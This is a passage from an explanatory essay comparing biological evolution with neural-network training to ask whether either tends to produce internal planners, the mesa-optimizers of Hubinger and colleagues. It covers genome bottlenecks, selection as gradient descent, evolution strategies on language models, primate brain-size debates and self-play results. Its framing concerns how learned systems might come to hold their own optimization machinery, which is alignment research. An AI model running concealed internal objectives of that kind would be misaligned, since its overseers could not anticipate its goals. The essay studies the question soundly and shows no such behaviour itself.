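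The compressed networks began with more skill but did not learn their own task any faster. Results on new tasks were mixed. A network compressed on digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. A simulated cheetah whose network was compressed about fivefold adapted to stronger gravity faster than an uncompressed one. The uncompressed cheetah had learned to move by tumbling or sliding.

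This matters for the idea that a small genome forced evolution to build planners. A fixed skill such as recognizing digits can pass through a narrow bottleneck without becoming a search procedure. The bottleneck favors compact wiring rules, and search is only one thing those rules might produce. The experiments do not rule out a stronger effect in real brains, where the required compression could be more than 100 times greater than in the video game.

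They also depart from biology in an important way, because both networks learned by gradient descent and weights that the large network had learned went back into the "genome". Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

Without that shortcut, selection produced fast learners in one simulation. A genetic algorithm scored networks after a short period of training, but offspring inherited mutated copies of their parents' weights from before training. The task was to match plants and animals with their attributes. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training, but they could learn it in 148 passes through the data, compared with about 1,600 without evolution. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. The genome listed every weight, so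 selection can favor fast learners without a bottleneck if it acts on how networks perform after learning.

### What deep learning lacks

Hubinger and colleagues call the indirect route from DNA to brain an information funnel. They think it puts pressure on evolution to compress the brain's structure, which might favor mesa-optimizers. Deep learning has no such funnel, because gradient descent sets the weights directly. A similar funnel could appear if developers used an automated search to design architectures, since a single design policy would then have to work for many problems.

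Even a modest model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 20 times as much as the human genome. Developers often train language models on trillions of tokens, so the weights still cannot store all the text word for word. But this limit is much looser than the genome's, and it leaves room for many narrow responses.

Evolution also changes brains indirectly, through development. A mutation changes a rule that operates while the brain grows, and the brain's own activity and experience then shape the result. Gradient descent adjusts the connections directly, so a network doesn't have to grow its weights from a compact description unless developers add that stage, as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

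The indirect route partly makes up for the poor information available to selection. By the πN formula, each parameter's useful movement would match its random movement after about 6,200 attempts in the digit experiment's small network, which had 1,973 parameters, and about 2 million in the large one, which had 636,010. A change to one wiring rule can also alter thousands of connections in a coordinated way. Some designs, such as a circuit that repeats across the whole cortex, may therefore be easier to reach by mutating rules than by adjusting connections separately, but only if the rules already produce useful kinds of variation.

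Zador argues that genome size is not a fixed barrier. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could have given humans a larger one. He suggests that the bottleneck may be beneficial because it favors rules that generalize. If so, networks trained without a bottleneck lose a source of generality as well as a restriction.

### Where the mathematics matches

Several derivations show that selection can follow a gradient even though mutation is blind. Their assumptions determine how much this says about real evolution.

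*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* analyzes a single mutating network rather than a population. Each mutation changes every weight by an independent random amount. One version sometimes accepts harmful mutations, with a probability that depends on how much they raise the loss. When mutations are very small, the weights follow gradient descent plus noise, and averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. In a test with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 evolved networks was almost identical to the network gradient descent produced.

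Individual runs can look very different from the average. For example, if half of the runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. A species has only one history, so the average may not describe how it evolved. The correspondence also fails when mutations are too large, and methods that combine networks or change their structure do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

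Grimmer objects that the acceptance rule comes from physics and has no basis in population genetics. He starts instead from a population that reproduces asexually, with continuous genes and mutations that follow a bell curve. If the genes vary only slightly, the average genotype changes by

change per generation = variance × slope of log fitness + noise

The noise arises because the calculation follows a randomly chosen part of the population. Suppose a population starts as identical clones and mutation adds 0.0001 to the variance in each generation. After 100 generations the variance is 0.01, and a slope of 3 moves the average by 0.03 in the next generation. Variance therefore acts as a learning rate. Grimmer shows that, with suitable noise, several more advanced optimizers also describe evolution, though Adam, a popular one, needs a small modification. *Information-geometric optimization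 with natural selection* (2019) derives a related result for changes in the frequencies of types, leaving out mutation and chance.

These results make it harder to dismiss the comparison on the grounds that evolution has no gradient. But the gradient may apply to something other than the weights of a finished network. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer treats the genotype as the source of a network's initial weights and learning rule. The network then learns during its life, and its fitness depends on the whole process. On this view, evolution corresponds to an outer loop that improves many training runs, as in Byrnes's comparison with training code, rather than to the updates within one run.

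Grimmer illustrates this with young birds that must identify predators and risk death each time they fail. Suppose a bird faces ten predators and each failure carries a 10 percent risk of death. A bird that fails only the first two times has an 81 percent chance of surviving (0.9²), one that fails five times has a 59 percent chance, and one born with the right responses is sure to survive. Selection can therefore favor fast learning or inborn knowledge, depending on how much the predators change between generations. Planning would be worthwhile only if it helped the birds avoid more failures than either of these did.

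Equivalence in a single step also leaves out the effects of having a population. Frans and Witkowski gave simulated genomes two genes. One determined fitness, and the other determined how much the first could change in offspring. When many lineages could survive, the second gene's value rose steadily, even though it didn't affect its bearer's fitness. When only the best genome survived each generation, the value showed no clear trend. Selection in a population can therefore favor the ability to adapt over many generations, while a step chosen only for its immediate effect does not. In this simulation, however, adapting meant producing varied offspring, not learning during life.

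### Evolved and gradient-trained networks

In direct comparisons, the two methods often reach similar scores. On a simulated pole-balancing task, both a genetic algorithm and gradient descent produced networks that kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps, though the networks applied different forces. In a task that involved matching plants and animals with attributes, networks trained by either method learned broad categories before narrow ones. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) reports comparable results for simulated chemical classifiers, with gradient descent slightly ahead.

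Evolution strategies extend the comparison to language models. The method makes random changes to a model's weights, scores each changed copy, and moves the original toward the copies that scored well. Qiu and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the weights of several models with only 30 copies per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

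| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning in every case, even though the researchers tuned the settings of reinforcement learning separately for each model. Thirty random changes can explore only 30 directions among billions, so most weights cannot have received accurate credit. Evolution strategies probably worked because gradient descent had already brought the models close to many good solutions during their initial training. The result therefore does not show that selection could build such a model from random weights.

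Countdown suits a test of search because a solver often has to try several combinations, but Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than search. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which also uses evolution strategies, examines how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train models to report what they know, with a score that depends on two separate outputs. Neither measure shows whether a model compares possible futures, and none of the other comparisons tested for planning either.

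Similar scores are a poor guide to how networks work internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each network turns the coordinates of a point into a color. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes another network that researchers trained by gradient descent to reproduce one of these images, a butterfly. Its output was nearly identical, but its internal patterns were much less regular than the evolved network's and did not follow the butterfly's main structures.

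Credit assignment may not be why the trained network's interior is less orderly. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and passed through many other images, while gradient descent had to match a finished picture from the start. Training on a different series of tasks might have produced a more orderly interior. Still, the example makes it risky to infer that an evolved network and a trained one both plan because they perform equally well on a maze or a puzzle.

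## Ecological and social explanations of large brains and their training counterparts

Few species have been tested for planning, so many biologists have compared brain sizes instead, which have been measured in more than a hundred primate species. They disagree about whether large brains evolved mainly to help animals get food or to help them deal with other members of their species. Training involves a similar distinction, because a developer can give a network hard problems to solve alone or opponents to play against.

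Ecological hypotheses hold that large brains help animals find food, remember where it is, and get it out of shells and other coverings. Fruit is the usual example because it is harder to find than leaves. Social hypotheses hold that large brains help animals track relationships, outwit rivals and learn from others. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, describe experiments on wild hamadryas baboons. Males held back from challenging a rival for his female if she showed a close interest in him, even when they knew from experience that they could beat him.

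Ecological and social explanations of large brains overlap. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) defines the social brain hypothesis as the claim that primates solve an ecological problem by living in cohesive groups and need large brains to hold those groups together. Evidence that ecology matters does not refute this version of the hypothesis, which starts from an ecological problem.

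### Group size, diet and brain size

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier tests in primates, which disagree about what explains brain size. In the best known, from 1992, Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera and found that those with larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. Extrapolating this relationship to humans gave a limit of about 150 stable relationships per person. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* puts the correlation in primates at 0.48 to 0.61, so group size accounts for 23 to 37 percent of the variation in relative neocortex size. Other researchers have also found the correlation, but *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (2021) notes that most of them used the same brain measurements.

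*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) came to the opposite conclusion using data from 144 species. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. None of its measures of social life predicted brain size.

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed how much such conclusions depend on the analysis. Using data on 40 primate species, they modelled brain size with every combination of six possible predictors, and included body weight in every model. This gave 63 models of whole-brain size and 63 of neocortex size, with each predictor appearing in 32 of each. The table shows how often five of the predictors were statistically significant.

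| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Age at female sexual maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Biologists studying the same primate species would probably attribute large brains to diet if they measured the whole brain and to group size if they measured the neocortex. One reason is that body size alone explains more than 90 percent of the variation in primate brain size. Other predictors, such as diet and group size, can explain only the remainder, and they are correlated with one another.

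The results also depend on the choice of data. When Wartel and colleagues updated the data on diet and other predictors in the 2017 study, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they substituted different brain measurements, group size became significant. Their update of Dunbar's analysis gave a human group size of 22 instead of 150, with a 95 percent prediction interval from nearly zero to about 310 million. An effect that loses significance may still be real, but neither diet nor group size is well enough supported to base a forecast about networks on it.

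Grabowski and colleagues used a method that accounts for species that may still be adapting to a recent change in diet. Across 128 species, diet and mating system both helped explain brain size. Together with group size, they explained about a third of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. Species with more complex mating systems generally had larger brains, but those living in larger groups had slightly smaller ones, so the direction of the social effect depends on how researchers measure social life.

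They also offer an explanation of the diet effect that has nothing to do with intelligence. Leaf-eaters need a large digestive system, which may leave less energy for the brain. If so, eating fruit left more energy for a large brain without making thought more useful, and the counterpart in training would be more compute rather than harder problems.

Evidence from other animals gives the social account less support. African mole-rats are a useful comparison because the species have similar ecologies but range from solitary to highly cooperative and colonial. According to *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* (2018), the solitary species tend to have larger brains and have more forebrain neurons. *Why big brains?* (2021) found links with both diet and social life in primates but mainly ecological ones in carnivores. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*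 (2026) extends the ecological account to octopuses and their relatives.

### Brain size, self-control and planning

Even a reliable explanation of brain size would be weak evidence about planning. Brains also process sights and sounds, control muscles and store memories, and any of these could explain extra tissue. Some of the animals most likely to plan, such as crows and jumping spiders, have small brains.

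MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, measured behavior instead, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. It passed if it searched in the new place. In the cylinder task, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food.

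Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Species with more varied diets also did better, particularly among primates, but group size was not a strong predictor. These results seemed to favor the ecological account. But *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds matched apes despite having much smaller brains. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) also cites a study in which pheasants that did poorly on such tasks had more varied diets.

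Both tasks are also only indirect tests of planning. An animal can pass them by suppressing a movement, without imagining any future. Planning probably requires this ability, since a planner must sometimes forgo what is in front of it, but an animal can suppress movements without ever planning.

Dunbar and Shultz reanalyzed the 2014 data by looking for groups of variables that rise and fall together across species, and their results led them to a social explanation. Across 14 primate species, success on the A-not-B task was associated with group size and the distance a group travels each day, while success on the cylinder task was more closely associated with a fruit diet. They argue that the A-not-B task measures a kind of self-control that holds groups together, and that the cylinder task measures an understanding of physical causes.

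This conclusion depends partly on how Dunbar and Shultz classify daily travel. They treat it as a social variable, because members of a group are more likely to drift apart on a long journey. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) uses the same variable as a measure of how hard it is to find food. Dunbar and Shultz also did not correct for shared ancestry, although they got similar results when they averaged species within each genus.

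Social life may favor narrower abilities than planning. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Those from species with larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. If this pattern is general, competition with others could produce animals that compete well but plan routes no better than solitary animals do.

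### A model of human brain evolution

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to explain human brain size with a mathematical model instead of correlations between species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe how it works. Each female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which bring in more energy when she faces one of four kinds of challenge:

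- In an ecological challenge, she works alone, for example by foraging.
- In a cooperative challenge, she and a partner work together.
- In individual competition, she tries to outsmart another female.
- In group competition, she and a partner try to outsmart another pair.

The modelers searched for the mixture of challenges that led to the brain and body sizes of *Homo sapiens*. The best fit was 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent group competition, with no individual competition. More cooperation led to smaller brains because each female could rely on her partner's skills. Competition set off arms races, but brains of human size then used too much energy to last. Large brains also required learning to keep bringing benefits at high levels of skill, which could happen if there is always more to learn from a culture.

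These percentages are the values that best reproduce known brain and body sizes, not observations of how early humans spent their time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data that could be used to check them directly. In the model, an adult's skill is also proportional to brain size, whether that skill consists of planning or well-practiced habits. At most, the model supports the idea that solitary problems favored skill.

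In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) later followed the model's evolution step by step and found that selection acted only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determined fertility, and not directly on brain size. Under demanding ecological conditions, genes that produced a larger brain also tended to produce more follicles later in life, so brain size increased as a by-product.

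The model assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles, so a larger brain can improve fitness only indirectly, such as by bringing in energy. Gradient descent likewise favors internal search only through its effect on a network's output.

### Copying instead of planning

An animal that can follow a companion to food does not need to work out a route. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (Chisausky, Daras and colleagues, 2025) lets young foragers in Kozielska and Weissing's simulation learn from older ones. A young forager can taste food it chose itself, taste food an older forager pointed out, or adopt the older forager's estimate of the food's quality without tasting it.

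Inborn preferences evolved when the environment stayed the same. When it changed greatly between generations, foragers learned only for themselves, since their elders' knowledge was out of date. A mixture of individual and social learning evolved when the change was moderate, although the outcome depended strongly on which kind of social learning was available. Foragers that simply adopted an elder's estimate could not discover that it was wrong.

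Copying might also explain why social primates have large brains. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, brain size and group size correlated at 0.72 in species that learned mainly from others and at 0.42 in those that relied more on learning by themselves. A larger group has more knowledge to copy, and a larger brain can store more of it. Dunbar's correlation could therefore arise without any pressure to outwit rivals or plan ahead.

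### Counterparts in training

Each account suggests a different kind of training, and a network could do well at any of them without searching.

| Demand on animals | Counterpart in training | How a network could succeed without search |
|---|---|---|
| Food that is hard to find or extract | Varied problems for a single agent, such as puzzles and programming | Heuristics that work across many problems |
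| Rivals that adapt | Self-play, in which a network plays against copies of itself | A fixed strategy that no opponent can exploit |
| Companions whose behavior matters | Training several agents together, or predicting human text | Learned associations between situations and behavior |
| Knowledge worth copying | Imitating experts | Reproducing the expert's usual choices |

Self-play has long been used to train game-playing AI, including the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It is useful because the opponent improves along with the learner, so a trick that beats the current opponent may fail against a later one. In terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this keeps adding new task instances. New instances stop appearing if the network finds a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is easy in a game as small as tic-tac-toe.

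### Self-play in language models

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. A single model played both sides and was rewarded only at the end of each game. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that had not been part of this training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows the average scores of a model with 4 billion parameters.

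| Further training | Kuhn poker only | All three games |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 37.4% | 39.7% |
| Self-play | 43.4% | 44.5% |

The original model scored 34.0 percent. Self-play improved the score more than imitation did, even with only one game. Adding two more games raised the self-play score by 1.1 percentage points, so most of the gain did not depend on the variety of games.

Some of the improvement may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers gained only 1.4 points from the same three games.

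Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents to find out whether an improving opponent mattered. These models improved less on the tests than the self-play model. One of them won none of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite early in training and 62.5 percent near the end. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play kept the model learning, while the other model had learned to exploit a fixed opponent.

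The win rates are weak evidence for that explanation. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half of its games against its earlier self. A model that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. Gemini may have been a poor training opponent at first because it was too strong, rather than because it never changed. In that case, self-play helps by providing an opponent of the right difficulty, and a program that generates harder puzzles as a network improves could help in the same way without any opponent.

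Single-agent training can produce similar transfer. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning on visual games for one player improved mathematical reasoning.

Comparisons of the two approaches need to keep computation equal. Liu and colleagues trained their one-game and three-game models for 400 steps each, but a step takes more computation when the model writes longer answers. A self-play game can also provide experience from both players, while a game against Gemini provides it from only one.

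### Written comparisons in poker

The benchmark scores do not show whether self-play produced planners, but the models' written reasoning is more informative. In one game of Kuhn poker, a model held a jack, the lowest card, and its opponent had bet. The model calculated that it would lose 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, then folded. The text contains two options, a predicted outcome for each and an explicit score, which together meet the definition of an optimizer.

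Such calculations became common. An automated classifier found them in 78 percent of games late in training, but in only 28 percent of the model's solutions to mathematics problems. Reasoning case by case carried over better, appearing in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. These figures describe what the models wrote, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether altering the calculations changed the choices.

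A further experiment showed that competition alone does not sustain this kind of reasoning. Liu and colleagues normally subtracted from each reward the average for that game and player position. If the first player wins 60 percent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. This correction separates good play from the advantage of moving first. Without it, in the same games and with the same self-play, the models' reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and they output only a move, such as a bet. Whether the models reasoned before acting therefore depended on a detail of credit assignment.

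### Predicting people

Language models also face a social demand in ordinary training, because people wrote most of the text they learn to predict. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could lead to mesa-optimization. People often act as optimizers, so predicting them may require reasoning about optimization, and a system that can do this could use the same machinery to make its own choices. The same reasoning applies to tasks that are not explicitly about people, if people produced the data.

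Suppose a story describes a town's streets, a closed bridge and a character who wants to reach the station. To predict which way the character turns, a model may have to find a route. If a user later describes another town and asks for directions, the same computation could produce the answer. A language model has to change very little to go from predicting a plan to proposing one, since it does both by writing text.

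The suggestion depends on how much planning the people in the data do and how much of it a model must reproduce. Someone who takes the same bus every morning is predictable from habit alone. Even a carefully planned choice may be easy to predict from similar cases, much as a chess player can guess a master's opening move without analyzing it. The pressure toward search should be greatest when the person's goal is clear, the situation is new and the text leaves out the reasoning, since the model could otherwise copy the reasoning one step at a time.

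Leela's chess network is the closest case with evidence from inside a network. It learned partly from a tree search's choices and shows signs of look-ahead, which supports the idea that learning to predict an optimizer can produce some of an optimizer's machinery. But a tree search is far more consistent than a person. The network also used its look-ahead for the same game it had learned to predict, so the example doesn't show that a model would reuse the machinery for a different purpose.

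### Whether settling the dispute would help developers

Even if biologists established that food, not social life, drove the growth of primate brains, developers could not conclude that puzzles produce planners more readily than self-play does. Self-play is a much purer form of competition than anything in the primate data. Its opponents are copies of the agent, updated as it learns, whereas a baboon's rivals are separate animals that are also its companions and potential mates.

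Even if the social account proved correct, it would be almost as hard to apply. Rivals might have mattered because they kept problems at the right difficulty, because they responded to every move, or because an animal had to predict what they wanted. These occur together in nature, but developers can separate them. A puzzle generator can adjust its difficulty, a scripted opponent can respond without learning, and a model can predict people in text without competing against them.

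An experiment on networks could therefore answer the developers' question more directly. Researchers could train identical networks with equal amounts of computation, some on Sokoban levels that get harder as the network improves and others on a two-player version against copies of themselves. They could then test both groups on new single-player levels and compare networks with similar success rates, using the probes and interventions that revealed plans in earlier Sokoban agents. If opponents have an effect beyond making the task harder, the networks trained by self-play should represent more alternative routes and be more likely to switch routes when the researchers block the one they have chosen.
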